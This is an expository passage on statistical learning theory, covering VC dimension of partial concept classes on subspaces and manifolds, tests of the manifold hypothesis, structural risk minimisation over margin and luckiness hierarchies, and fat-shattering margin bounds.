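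For k = 1, the subspaces are lines through the origin. The partial class cannot label both x and −x with 0, since w·x and −w·x are never both negative. After we fill in the zeros, a concept from any other line labels both points 0, so the total class shatters the pair. It shatters no three points, because they would have to lie on one line to all get label 1, and then two would be on the same side of the origin or one would be the origin, which always has label 1. Filling in the zeros raises the VC dimension from 1 to 2, which is well below the general bound of 10.

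For k = 10 and N = 10,000, the VC dimension is 10 for the partial class, less than 100 for the total class, and 10,000 for ordinary halfspaces. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, these correspond to about 290, 2,100 and 200,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

A learner doesn't need to find V. Every halfspace of the larger space, restricted to V, is a halfspace of V, so halfspaces have VC dimension k on these data. Uniform convergence therefore holds, and any halfspace that fits a large enough sample has low error. Under the margin assumption, by contrast, ERM over halfspaces can fail at any sample size.

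### When filling in zeros works

The same count works whenever the class of supports has low VC dimension. Let s be that dimension, with each support treated as a total function that is 1 on the support and 0 elsewhere, and let d be the VC dimension of the partial class. On n points, the supports pick out at most (en/s)^s subsets. Concepts whose supports pick out the same subset are all defined on every point in it, so they label it in at most (en/d)^d ways. The product of these bounds is less than 2^n once n reaches 5(d + s), so setting each concept to 0 outside its support gives a total class of VC dimension below 5(d + s). For k-dimensional subspaces, d and s both equal k.

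Alon and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order by treating ⋆ as a third label that the learner must predict. They prove in Proposition 23 that this harder problem is learnable exactly when the partial class and its supports both have finite VC dimension, and that ERM works under the same condition. The subspace result follows from this proposition, and the count above gives the explicit constant.

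A total class of finite VC dimension can disambiguate a partial class even when the supports have infinite VC dimension. For example, every subset of the domain is a support in the class of all functions with values 0 and ⋆, yet the constant function 0 alone disambiguates this class. No total class of finite VC dimension disambiguates the biclique class H_∞ or the margin class in infinite-dimensional space, so the supports of both must have infinite VC dimension.

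Some families of curved surfaces meet the condition. Suppose the data lie on an unknown circle in N-dimensional space, and a hyperplane, not necessarily through the origin, separates the labels. Three points determine a circle, so circles shatter three points but not four. The labels change at most twice around the circle, so no hyperplane gives alternating labels to four points on it. Both d and s are therefore 3, and setting the undefined labels to 0 gives a total class with VC dimension below 30 for every N.

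*Algebraic varieties*, the solution sets of polynomial equations, extend this example. *Testing the variety hypothesis* (2025) proposes varieties of a given dimension and bounded degree as an alternative to smooth manifolds. A variety's degree is the number of points, including complex ones, where a typical flat of complementary dimension meets it. By a classical result, a variety of dimension k and degree r that doesn't split into smaller varieties lies in a flat of dimension at most k + r − 1. Within that flat, polynomials of degree at most r define the variety. The number of coefficients in such a polynomial depends on k and r but not on N, and this number bounds the VC dimension of the supports. If the labels come from the sign of another polynomial of bounded degree, the VC dimension of the partial class is also bounded independently of N, so filling in zeros works here too.

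### Every finite sample lies on a smooth curve

If the surface can have any smooth shape, the assumption has no effect. Any finite set of points lies on a smooth curve that doesn't cross itself, so assuming that the data lie on some smooth curve excludes no sample. Halfspaces on unknown smooth curves still shatter e_1, …, e_N, and their VC dimension is still N. Realisability for a partial class concerns only finite samples, so even points spread uniformly through a ball count as data on a smooth curve.

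The assumption starts to matter when we limit how sharply the surface bends. The usual measure is the reach, the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius r has reach r. The reach is also small if two separate parts of the surface come close together, because a point halfway between them has two nearest points.

The boundary between the labels also matters, and bounding its reach is not enough, because boundaries of bounded reach can still shatter arbitrarily many points. Narayanan and Niyogi show this in *On the sample complexity of learning smooth cuts on a manifold*, using points on a line in the plane. For any choice of labels, some smooth curve passes above the points labelled 1 and below the points labelled 0. Shrinking the curve's height by a large factor makes it almost straight but keeps each point on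 the same side. For points 0.001 apart with alternating labels, a wave of height 10⁻⁷ is enough, and its curvature never exceeds 1.

Narayanan and Niyogi extend this construction to spheres of dimension two or more. On a sphere of radius greater than τ, boundaries with reach at least τ give a class of infinite VC dimension. On a sphere of radius exactly τ, these boundaries are the cuts made by halfspaces. On a smaller sphere there are no such boundaries, so the class contains only the two constant functions. When the VC dimension is infinite, the class is too rich to learn for every distribution, even if the learner knows the surface exactly.

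### A gap between the labels

Requiring points with different labels to be at least γ apart rules out these tiny waves. Narayanan and Niyogi remark that such a margin makes the VC dimension finite. Even when the surface is unknown, any shattered set must lie on a single surface, and its points must be at least γ apart. A closed curve of length L contains at most L/γ such points. With L = 10 and γ = 0.1, the partial class has VC dimension at most 100 in any ambient dimension.

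For surfaces of dimension d ≥ 2, a bound on the volume is not enough, because a surface of very small volume can have long, thin tentacles that extend to distant points. A lower bound on the reach prevents this. If a closed surface has reach at least τ, a ball of radius r < τ around any of its points contains a part of the surface with volume at least of order r^d. So for γ ≤ τ, a surface of volume V contains at most V/γ^d points that are at least γ apart, up to a factor that depends on d. The same bound holds for the VC dimension of the partial class, and it does not depend on N.

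*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) studies surfaces with the same limits on dimension, volume and reach. Narayanan and Mitter's *Sample Complexity of Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* shows that, for similar classes, ERM can find a surface whose average squared distance from the data is close to the smallest possible. The number of unlabelled points ERM needs does not depend on N, but the paper's upper bound on this number grows exponentially with d.

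It appears to be open whether a total class can match the dimension-free bound for separated labels on such surfaces. Setting each partial function to 0 where it is undefined fails even in the plane. A nearly straight curve can pass through any chosen subset of closely spaced points on a line and miss the rest, so if all the data on the curve have label 1, the filled-in functions shatter the points. The cells used earlier for separated labels give a total class of finite VC dimension for each N, but that dimension grows exponentially with N.

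The theorem of Bourneuf and colleagues does not rule out a better class. It uses concepts defined on exponentially many bit strings, many of them far apart, and a surface of bounded volume and reach cannot contain all of those strings. Proving that no total class works would require a different construction, with concepts that fit on small surfaces.

### A bound on the density

Narayanan and Niyogi avoid the problem of wavy boundaries in another way, by restricting the distribution. They assume that its density is at most ρ times the density of the uniform distribution on the surface. For a d-dimensional surface with reach at least κ and a boundary with reach at least τ, they prove that the following order of examples is enough:

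(log(1/δ) + P·d·log(dρ/ε))/ε²

Here P is the packing number of the surface, the largest number of disjoint balls it can hold when their radius is proportional to ε/ρ times the smallest of τ, κ and a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cut that fits the sample then has error at most ε. The bound does not depend on the ambient dimension.

The proof divides the surface into pieces so small that each is nearly flat and any boundary that crosses it is nearly straight. Within a piece, a boundary differs from a hyperplane only inside a thin slab. Because the density is bounded, the slab contains little of the data, so the difference hardly matters. Without a bound on the density, a distribution could put all its weight on closely spaced points inside the slab.

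The packing number grows roughly like (ρ/ε)^d, so the sample size grows roughly like ρ^d/ε^(d+2). On a two-dimensional surface, halving ε multiplies the sample size by about 16. The sample size must depend to some extent on the packing number. Suppose the data are spread evenly over many small, well-separated caps on a sphere, each with its own label. A cut can fit all the caps in the sample and still be wrong on every other cap, so the sample must include points from almost all of them.

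Partial concepts cannot express a bound on the density, because they allow every distribution on a concept's support, including one concentrated on a few points. The recipe based on legal samples cannot express it either, because a distribution of bounded density can produce any arrangement of points, so no sample is illegal. The smooth cuts on a large sphere are therefore unlearnable as a partial class, although they are learnable for every fixed ρ.

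*Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability* (Hanneke, Moran and Thiessen, 2025) allows any distribution-dependent guarantee, as long as it holds for every concept in the class. The paper shows that only three kinds of learning rate are possible. The error falls exponentially with the sample size n exactly when the class is finite. Otherwise, it falls like 1/n if the VC-eluder dimension is finite, and can fall arbitrarily slowly if that dimension is infinite. The model allows some distributions to be easier than others, but it doesn't restrict which concepts in the class can be the target under a given distribution.

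### The cost of computation

Learning may take too long even with enough data. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) show that when inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, a bound on the surface's reach is not enough by itself to guarantee that an efficient algorithm can learn a neural network from them.

One example is a smooth curve that winds through the N-dimensional cube. It follows a Gray code, an ordering of bit strings in which neighbouring strings differ in one bit, so it visits exponentially many corners of the cube. Selected coordinates of a random point on the curve look almost like random bits. Small neural networks can compute parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among chosen bits is odd. But learning these functions takes exponentially many statistical queries, which are requests for approximate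 averages over the data. Most practical algorithms, including gradient-based training, can be described as making such queries.

The curve is one-dimensional, and the result holds even if the algorithm's designer knows the curve in advance. The difficulty is computational, because there are only 2^N parities on N bits, so on the order of N examples suffice by the bound for finite classes.

Learning is efficient when a polynomial number of samples comes close to almost every part of the surface, because networks of bounded size and depth cannot change too quickly between nearby inputs, so a learner can copy the value at the closest example. For a fixed intrinsic dimension, polynomially many samples are enough if the reach grows faster than √N, because the volume can then grow only polynomially. The hard curves exist when the reach grows more slowly than N^α for some α < 1/2. Kiani and colleagues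 leave open what happens at exactly √N.

They also trained networks on both cases. With inputs on a 10-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples gave low error in every ambient dimension they tried. Training on inputs from the winding curve worked only when the ambient dimension was small.

### Whether real data lie on manifolds

*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that machine-learning researchers often use "manifold" in a loose, non-mathematical sense. In that sense, it means only that realistic data occupy a small part of the space, which does not give the values for dimension, reach or volume that the theorems need.

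Estimates of the dimension vary between classes, even for simple images. Kiani and colleagues used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to estimate the number of directions in which images can vary. For MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the estimates range from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2. For clothing images with the same number of pixels, they range from 125 to 596 across classes.

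These values are lower than the number of pixels, but very high for bounds that grow exponentially with d. When d = 66, halving the distance between points can multiply a packing number by about 7 × 10¹⁹. Data may therefore lie on a low-dimensional surface without any of these guarantees being useful.

Reach and volume are harder to check. Koulakis and Seibold (2026) note in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* that researchers can rarely observe either in realistic data. They built families of images in which both can be measured, such as images of simple shapes that vary in size, orientation and position. These images form four-dimensional surfaces in a 4,096-dimensional pixel space. Researchers can use such collections to test methods for estimating geometry, but not to determine the reach of natural photographs.

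A formal test of whether a surface fits the data must first specify a class of surfaces, and the hypothesis being tested depends on that class. The procedure in *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) takes a large sample and either concludes that no surface in the class fits or certifies that one fits under somewhat looser limits.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the vectors that language models use to represent words and word fragments lie on a manifold. For each vector, they counted the others within a distance r. On a manifold of bounded curvature, the logarithm of this count should rise linearly with the logarithm of r, and the slope gives the dimension. They found significant changes in slope in all four models they tested: GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B.

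A vocabulary is a finite set, so its token vectors certainly lie on some smooth curve. Robinson and colleagues reject the narrower hypothesis that they lie on a surface with a given reach. They acknowledge that sharp curvature near some tokens could explain the result as well as a true break in the surface could. Their finding also concerns the internal vectors of a few models, so it provides little evidence about images or sound.

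### Scoring a target against the distribution

Real data are more likely to lie near a surface, or mostly on it, than exactly on it. In the realisable setting, partial concepts allow only data that lie exactly on the surface. Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, instead keep a total class C and score how well each function suits the distribution. They designed the model for learners with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

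A compatibility function χ gives each function f and point x a value between 0 and 1. The compatibility of f with the distribution D is the average of χ(f, x) over points drawn from D, and 1 minus this average is called the unlabelled error rate. For a margin assumption, χ(f, x) is 1 if x is farther than γ from the boundary of f and 0 otherwise, so the unlabelled error rate is the probability that x is within γ of the boundary. For a manifold assumption, each f can consist of a surface and a labelling rule, with χ(f, x) decreasing as x moves away from the surface. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate these averages because χ does not use the label.

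Suppose C is finite, the target is in C, and its unlabelled error rate is zero. Let C_ε be the set of functions in C with unlabelled error rate at most ε. Balcan and Blum prove that the following numbers of examples are enough to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

- (ln|C| + ln(2/δ))/ε unlabelled examples
- (ln|C_ε| + ln(2/δ))/ε labelled examples

The proof uses the counting argument for finite classes twice. The unlabelled examples eliminate every function outside C_ε, and the labelled ones then eliminate the inaccurate functions that remain. If C has a million functions and only ten are in C_ε, then for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the learner needs 383 unlabelled examples and 153 labelled ones. The ordinary bound for C requires 369 labelled examples.

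The target doesn't have to satisfy the assumption perfectly. If its unlabelled error rate is t, a similar theorem still gives error ε, with C_ε replaced by the functions whose rate is at most t + 2ε. Agnostic learning of partial concepts gives a weaker guarantee here, because undefined values count as mistakes. If 10% of the data lie in the strip around the boundary, the corresponding partial concept has error at least 10%, and the learner only has to come within ε of that error. In Balcan and Blum's model, the target also labels the points in the strip, and the learner can get those right too.

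For infinite classes, the number of unlabelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the functions x ↦ χ(f, x), which can be much larger than the VC dimension of C. VC dimension is a poor measure of how many labelled examples are needed. If the data form two well-separated clusters, the linear classifiers that pass between them are nearly identical on the data, but they can still have the full VC dimension of the class because they can shatter points in the empty space between the clusters. Balcan and Blum therefore use the expected number of labellings that the compatible functions produce on a random sample from D.

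In one of their examples, each observation is a pair of points on the same side of an unknown hyperplane, drawn independently given the label. With enough unlabelled pairs, every remaining candidate is close to the target, its opposite, or one of the two constant functions. An efficient algorithm can then learn the target from a single labelled example.

How much a preference for boundaries that avoid clusters helps depends on the distribution. If the data are uniform in a ball, it eliminates almost nothing. The preference can also mislead the learner. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions on a line, with means −0.5 and 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The best boundary is at 0, where the data are densest, so a score that favours sparse regions would push the learner away from it. As a safeguard, Balcan and Blum suggest interleaving the compatibility ranking with a ranking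 fixed in advance. A good function then appears at most about twice as far down the combined list as in whichever ranking places it higher, which adds only a constant to the description length in their bound.

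## Structural risk minimisation when the data choose the hierarchy

The PAC guarantee for the margin class requires a value of γ before any data arrive, but people rarely know in advance how wide the margin will be. They would like a guarantee that uses the margin a support vector machine achieves on the data. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out in a 1974 book, lets the data choose among several classes. However, its proof requires the classes to be fixed beforehand, and margin classes as originally defined did not meet this requirement.

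### Classes fixed in advance

SRM starts from a sequence of total classes H_1, H_2, …, usually of growing VC dimension. Suppose that for each i, with probability at least 1 − δ over n examples, every h in H_i has true error at most its training error plus B_i(n, δ). Uniform convergence gives a B_i(n, δ) of order √((d_i + log(1/δ))/n) when H_i has VC dimension d_i.

Using the same δ for every class would not work, because the chances of failure add up over infinitely many classes. SRM therefore allows class i a failure probability of only δ/(i(i+1)). Since 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1), these probabilities add up to exactly δ. By the union bound, all the guarantees hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the learner can look at the data before choosing i and h. SRM chooses the pair that minimises

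(training error of h) + B_i(n, δ/(i(i+1))).

The split adds log(i(i+1)) to the log(1/δ) term, an increase of about 9.2 at i = 100. If H_100 contains 2^100 functions, then for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the bound for finite classes in the realisable setting requires 1,479 examples without the split and 1,663 with it.

To see how SRM trades fit against complexity, let H_i contain 2^i functions, and take n = 2,000 and δ = 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality gives

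B_i(n, δ/(i(i+1))) = √((i·ln 2 + ln(i(i+1)/δ))/(2n)),

which is 0.064 for i = 10 and 0.144 for i = 100. If the best function in H_10 has training error 6% and the best in H_100 has 1%, the totals are 12.4% and 15.4%, so SRM prefers the simpler function.

These penalties are valid for every distribution, but *Model Selection and Error Estimation* notes that they can be too conservative for a specific one. That criticism led to penalties computed from the data. These can still be used with classes chosen in advance, but with margins the classes also depend on the data.

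### A class that depends on the sample

A halfspace's margin is defined only relative to a set of points. The obvious hierarchy for margins puts halfspaces with margin at least 1/i in class i, so the contents of each class change with the sample. Every halfspace belongs to class i for some sample, so a union bound over everything the class might contain would have to cover all halfspaces.

Even for a fixed sample, the class of halfspaces with margin at least γ on it can have large VC dimension. Suppose a unit vector w has margin greater than γ on the sample, and let v_1, …, v_{N−1} be orthogonal unit vectors perpendicular to w. For small enough a > 0, the halfspaces with normal vectors w + a(y_1v_1 + … + y_{N−1}v_{N−1}) still have margin at least γ on the sample for every choice of signs y_i. These halfspaces also shatter v_1, …, v_{N−1}, so the class has VC dimension at least N − 1, however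 wide the margin.

A bound can be completely wrong if the sample defines the class. Suppose the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and every point is labelled 1. After seeing the sample, we choose the class containing only the function that is 1 at the sample points and 0 elsewhere. This class has VC dimension 0, and its function fits the sample perfectly. For a class of one function fixed in advance, a perfect fit to 1,000 examples would guarantee an error below 0.5% with δ = 0.01, but the true error of this function is 100%.

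In a 1998 tutorial on support vector machines, Burges reports that the original SRM argument for them has this flaw and a subtler one. The argument defines classes so that no training point lies in the strip around the boundary, but test points can still fall there and must be given some label. Giving them all the same label, or counting them all as errors, makes the VC dimension higher than the margin bound allows.

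### Gap-tolerant classifiers

The bound does hold if points in the strip count as correct. Burges calls the resulting functions gap-tolerant classifiers. Each consists of a ball of diameter D and two parallel hyperplanes a distance M apart. It labels points inside the ball +1 or −1 according to their side of the strip between the hyperplanes. Points in the strip or outside the ball get no label and never count as errors.

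The ball and the strip are part of the classifier's definition, so its margin is known before any data arrive. We can therefore put all classifiers with D²/M² ≤ i into class i and apply SRM to this fixed sequence. Training must choose a classifier that labels every training point, though it may label some incorrectly.

In N dimensions, the VC dimension of class i is at most min(i, N) + 1. Since D = 2R and M = 2γ, the ratio D²/M² equals R²/γ². In the plane, with D = 2, gap-tolerant classifiers can shatter three points if M is at most 3/2, two if M is between 3/2 and 2, and one if M is at least 2. The proof of the VC bound assumes that the points hardest to rule out as shatterable are the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. Burges knew of no rigorous proof of this assumption, but Don Hush and Clint Scovel supplied one in 2001.

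A gap-tolerant classifier takes the same three values as a partial concept, but its error is counted differently. Alon and colleagues count an undefined value as a mistake, so a low error means that few data fall where the concept is undefined. Points in a gap-tolerant classifier's strip don't count as mistakes, so it can have zero error even when most of the data fall there.

The earlier example of ERM failing in 10,000 dimensions shows how. The halfspace in that example fitted 2,000 examples but misclassified every point outside the sample. Dividing its weights on the unseen points' coordinates by 1,000 leaves all its labels unchanged. The sample now has a margin of about 0.023, and the unseen points lie on the wrong side of the boundary, within 0.00003 of it. The gap-tolerant classifier with the same boundary and a strip just narrow enough to exclude the sample is scored as making no errors,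 because points inside the strip are not counted as mistakes. The halfspace itself is wrong on about 82% of the data.

A support vector machine has to label points in the strip, so Burges concludes that the argument suggests why the machine works but does not prove it. The argument was still useful in practice for choosing the width of a kernel. Burges trained machines with Gaussian kernels, which separate images in an infinite-dimensional space, on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 60,000. The user must choose the kernel's width. The VC bound based on D²/M² was roughly 100 times the measured test error, but both were lowest at the same width. For the digits 2 to 9, the squared width that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best one. A tighter bound, based on the number of training points that determine the boundary, had no minimum over the widths tried, so it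 could not be used to choose the width.

### Luckiness

John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony showed how to let the hierarchy depend on the data, first in *A Framework for Structural Risk Minimisation* (1996) and then in the journal version, *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998). They start with a full hypothesis class H and a luckiness function L, which gives each hypothesis h a number L(x_1, …, x_n; h) that depends on the sample points but not on their order. For halfspaces, this number can be the margin of h on those points. If two hypotheses fit the sample equally well, the learner should prefer the one with the larger value of L.

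The level of h on a set of points is the number of labellings of those points that hypotheses at least as lucky as h produce. The classical proof of uniform convergence compares the training sample with a second sample of the same size, so it needs a bound on the level over both samples together. A low level on the training sample alone is not enough for a guarantee, because the single-function class above has level 1 on its own sample.

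Shawe-Taylor and colleagues state this as a condition on L, which they call probable smoothness. It requires a function φ, known in advance, such that with probability at least 1 − δ over a double sample of 2n points, every hypothesis that fits the first half has level at most φ(L, δ) on all 2n points, where L is the hypothesis's luckiness on the first half alone. Luckiness on the observed points must therefore limit the number of labellings on points the learner has not seen.

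In simplified form, the main theorem is as follows. Choose positive weights p_1, p_2, … that add up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that makes no training errors and satisfies φ(L, p_iδ/4) ≤ 2^i for some i has true error at most

(2/n)(i + log₂(4/(p_iδ))).

The weights p_i split the failure probability across the values of i, as the factors 1/(i(i+1)) do in classical SRM, so it is enough to prove the theorem for one i with p_i = 1. Suppose some hypothesis makes no errors on the training sample but has true error above ε. On a second sample, it makes at least εn/2 errors with probability at least 1/2. The probability that such a hypothesis exists is therefore at most twice the probability that, on a double sample, some hypothesis makes no errors on the first half and at least εn/2 on the second.

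By smoothness, such a hypothesis has level at most 2^i on the double sample, except with probability δ/4. The hypotheses of level at most 2^i together produce at most 2^i labellings, because luckiness puts them in nested sets. We pair each point of the first half with one of the second and swap each pair with probability 1/2, which leaves the distribution of the double sample unchanged. A labelling with at least εn/2 errors has all of them in the second half with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). The total failure probability is at most 2(δ/4 + 2^i·2^(−εn/2)), which equals δ when ε = (2/n)(i + log₂(4/δ)).

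One of the four luckiness functions in the 1998 paper uses the VC dimension measured on the sample, the size of the largest subset of the sample that H shatters. A smaller value is luckier. Suppose H shatters some k points of a double sample. About half of them fall in the first half, which is the training sample, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that fewer than k/4 do is at most e^(−k/8). If the learner observes a value of v on the training sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the value on the double sample is at most the larger of 4v and 8 ln(1/δ). The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma turns this into a bound on the number of labellings. When data in 10,000 dimensions lie on a ten-dimensional subspace, halfspaces through the origin shatter at most ten of the points, and the learner gets the smaller bound without having assumed a subspace.

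Margins are harder to handle because a halfspace with a wide margin on the first half of the double sample can pass very close to a few points in the second half. The full definition of smoothness therefore allows a small fraction η of the double sample to be deleted before counting labellings. The deleted points may be misclassified, so the error bound includes an extra term of order η·log n.

### The margin bound and its constants

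In *Sparsity vs. Large Margins for Linear Classifiers*, Herbrich, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor state the resulting margin bound with a slightly sharper estimate of the richness of linear functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every halfspace through the origin that fits n examples in a ball of radius R with margin γ has true error at most

(2/n)(k·log₂(8en/k)·log₂(32n) + log₂(8n/δ)), where k = ⌊64R²/γ²⌋.

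The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound, and γ is the margin on the sample, but the constants are large. Even if the margin equals the radius R, the bound falls below 1 only after about 35,000 examples. For γ = R/10, it falls below 1 after about 4.9 million examples and reaches 0.05 after about 157 million. If the whole distribution has a margin of R/10, the Perceptron's expected error is at most 0.05 after 2,000 examples.

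*PAC-Bayes & Margins* later removed a factor of log² n and reduced the constant from about 1,000 in the 1998 version to 9 or 18. Burges quotes a theorem of Vapnik that has no such constant. The theorem bounds the average error of the widest-margin hyperplane through the origin, trained on n − 1 examples, by the average of D²/M² over samples of size n, divided by n. Because this bound is on an average over training sets, it does not bound the error of the classifier learned from any particular one.

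### Counting only what the algorithm could return

The luckiness theorem covers every hypothesis in H that fits the sample, whichever algorithm found it. Herbrich and Williamson (2002), in *Algorithmic Luckiness*, instead fix the algorithm and consider only the functions it could have learned. On a double sample of 2n points, these are the functions it returns when trained on each possible choice of n points. There are fewer than 4^n of them, even if H is infinite.

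That count alone is too large to give a useful bound, so luckiness narrows it. The proof needs to cover only the functions returned for training sets at least as lucky as the actual one. For example, the hyperplane that a support vector machine finds depends only on its support vectors, the training points closest to the boundary. On a double sample, at most (2en/k)^k functions can arise from k or fewer support vectors. The swapping argument then bounds the error by

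(2/n)(k·log₂(2en/k) + log₂(2/δ))

for a value of k fixed in advance. With 10,000 examples, 50 support vectors and δ = 0.01, this is 0.102. Splitting δ over all values of k, so that the data can determine k, raises it to 0.105.

Herbrich and Williamson also give a bound for maximum-margin classifiers that combines the margin, the sparsity of the weight vector and how much the data cluster. Because the analysis focuses on the algorithm, the bound covers only halfspaces that the algorithm could have returned, even if others have the same margin on the same data.

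### What luckiness leaves unexplained

Alon and colleagues object that the luckiness framework does not give a clear notion of learnability. The fundamental theorem identifies exactly which total classes are learnable, but no comparable theorem identifies the tasks that luckiness makes learnable. The conditions on L are enough to prove bounds case by case, but nobody knows whether they are necessary in general.

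Despite this objection, the framework keeps its practical advantage, which is that a learner can compute the bound from its sample without assuming anything about the distribution's margin. If one data point in 10,000 falls near the boundary, the distribution has no margin, and the realisable PAC guarantee for the margin class does not apply. But a sample of 1,000 points will probably still have a margin, and the luckiness bound still holds.

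The bound is sometimes uninformative. For points spread uniformly from −1 to 1 and labelled by a threshold at 0, the margin on n points is typically about 2/n, so R²/γ² is about n²/4 and the bound exceeds 1 for every n. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so this case is easy in ordinary PAC theory.

### SRM over partial classes

Alon and colleagues show that partial concepts can provide the same kind of guarantee with the classical form of SRM. They fix a sequence of partial classes H_1, H_2, … before seeing the data. Each class has a learner A_i and a bound B_i with the following property: for any distribution at all, with probability at least 1 − δ, if some concept in H_i fits the n examples, the output of A_i has true error at most B_i(n, δ). The distribution need not be realisable by H_i. A learner based on sample compression achieves

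B_i(n, δ) = O((VC(H_i)·log² n + log(1/δ))/n).

SRM picks the class with the smallest B_i(n, δ/(i(i+1))) among those that fit the sample, and returns the output of that class's learner. The union bound works as it does for total classes. Checking whether a class fits requires the data, but the class does not change with them, because each partial concept has its own undefined strip.

For margins, the classes are H_{R,γ} with R = j and γ = 1/k for all positive whole numbers j and k. Alon and colleagues list the pairs so that (j, k) appears no later than position (j+1)²(k+1)². Suppose the data have radius 1 and margin 0.13. Rounding 1/0.13 up to 8 gives the class with R = 1 and γ = 0.125, which raises R²/γ² from 59 to 64. The pair (1, 8) appears no later than position 324, so splitting δ across the classes adds at most 11.6 to log(1/δ).

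If a sample has radius R̂ and margin γ̂, the error of the output is then at most of order

(R̂²/γ̂²)·(log² n)/n + log(1/δ)/n,

which is the form of the 1998 bound. Rounding to whole numbers needs some care with units. Data with radius 0.01 and margin 0.001 have a ratio of 10, but rounding the radius up to 1 makes it 1,000. Indexing the classes by the ratio alone avoids this. Let H_k contain the partial concepts for which every finite labelled sample has a margin of at least 1/k times its radius. Its VC dimension is still of order k², and for k = 10 the split costs only 4.7.

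The VC dimension of a margin class is also at most N + 1, so these bounds remain useful for the uniform data on a line, where R²/γ² is very large.

The 1998 theorem is stronger in one respect, because it covers every halfspace that achieves the margin, including the one a support vector machine returns. The new bound covers only the output of the learner A_i, which need not be a halfspace.

SRM also extends to samples that no class fits perfectly, by minimising the smallest training error in H_i plus a penalty of order √((VC(H_i)·log² n + log(1/δ))/n). Points in the undefined strip count as training errors, so SRM can choose a wider margin that leaves a few points in the strip. Suppose that, for 10,000 examples with radius 1, a margin of 0.1 fits them all, while a margin of 0.5 leaves 3% of them in the strip. Ignoring constants, logarithms and δ, the penalties are √(100/10,000) = 0.1 and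 √(4/10,000) = 0.02, so SRM chooses the wider margin, with a total of 0.05 rather than 0.1. Alon and colleagues also give a sharper penalty that shrinks as the training error falls. With that penalty, the totals are about 0.01 for the narrow margin and 0.034 for the wide one, so SRM chooses the narrow margin.

### From a luckiness function to partial classes

The same approach works for other luckiness functions. Alon and colleagues call a luckiness function projective if a hypothesis is always at least as lucky on a selection of the sample points as on the whole sample. Margins are projective because removing points cannot shrink the margin. Any other luckiness function becomes projective if we replace its value on each sample with the smallest value it takes on any selection of that sample's points.

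This replacement shows that the luck in the earlier single-function example was false. Suppose a function is lucky only when it is 1 at the sample points and 0 everywhere else. It may be lucky on a sample of two or more distinct points, but then it isn't lucky on any one of them alone, because it is also 1 at the others. The projective version therefore counts it as unlucky.

Let L be a projective luckiness function on a total class H. A partial concept is r-lucky if some h in H agrees with it on its support and has luckiness at least r on every finite sequence of points from the support. The r-lucky concepts form a partial class that does not depend on the sample. For margins, this class is the partial halfspaces with margin r.

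A labelled sample fits this partial class exactly when some h in H fits the sample and has luckiness at least r on it. Given such an h, the partial function that equals h on the sample points and is undefined elsewhere is r-lucky, because L is projective. Conversely, any r-lucky concept that fits the sample extends to a member of H with luckiness at least r on the sample.

For the VC dimension measured on the sample, converting to partial concepts removes the need for a smoothness argument. The partial concepts are the members of H restricted to regions where H shatters at most v points. If this partial class shatters a set, H shatters it too, and the set lies inside one region, so it has at most v points. For halfspaces through the origin, the regions include all v-dimensional subspaces, so SRM over v = 1, 2, 3, … handles data on an unknown subspace of unknown dimension.

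In general, the smoothness conditions of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues imply a bound on the VC dimension of the r-lucky class, at least on typical samples, which is enough for SRM. Alon and colleagues do not give a full formal comparison, but they say their version has nearly all the essential features of the older one. Their version can also combine unrelated assumptions in a single list, alternating between halfspaces with margins, halfspaces on unknown subspaces, and arbitrary boundaries between well-separated labels. With three sequences, the class at position i in its own sequence moves to about position 3i in the combined list, which adds about 2.2 to log(1/δ).

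## Margin bounds for real-valued predictors

Many learning algorithms compute a real number before they choose a label. A support vector machine computes w·x, a boosted classifier adds up weighted votes, and both predict the sign of the result. We can keep these real-valued functions, which are total, and use the margin when we count training errors. For labels y = ±1, the margin of a function f on an example (x, y) is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. For a linear function with ‖w‖ = 1, the margin is the signed distance from x to the boundary.

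A margin bound counts a training example as an error unless its margin is at least γ. On new data, only the sign matters. The bound has the form

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (penalty for the richness of the functions at scale γ).

Training points near the boundary therefore count against the classifier, while new points near the boundary are labeled as usual. Gap-tolerant classifiers ignore both, so one could have zero error even when its halfspace was wrong on most of the data. The margin bound also holds for every distribution, although its first term is large if the data have no margin.

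### The fat-shattering dimension

The usual measure of richness at scale γ is the fat-shattering dimension. A class F of real-valued functions γ-shatters the points x_1, …, x_d if there are thresholds r_1, …, r_d such that, for every choice of labels y_1, …, y_d, some f in F satisfies y_i(f(x_i) − r_i) ≥ γ for all i. The fat-shattering dimension of F at scale γ is the size of the largest set that F γ-shatters.

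If a nondecreasing function from the real line to [−1/2, 1/2] is at least γ above the threshold at one point and at least γ below the threshold at the next point to the right, the second threshold must exceed the first by at least 2γ. Only ⌊1/(2γ)⌋ such thresholds fit in the interval, so the fat-shattering dimension of the class of these functions is 5 at γ = 0.1 and grows without limit as γ approaches 0. For linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 on a ball of radius R, the dimension is at most R²/γ², regardless of the number of coordinates.

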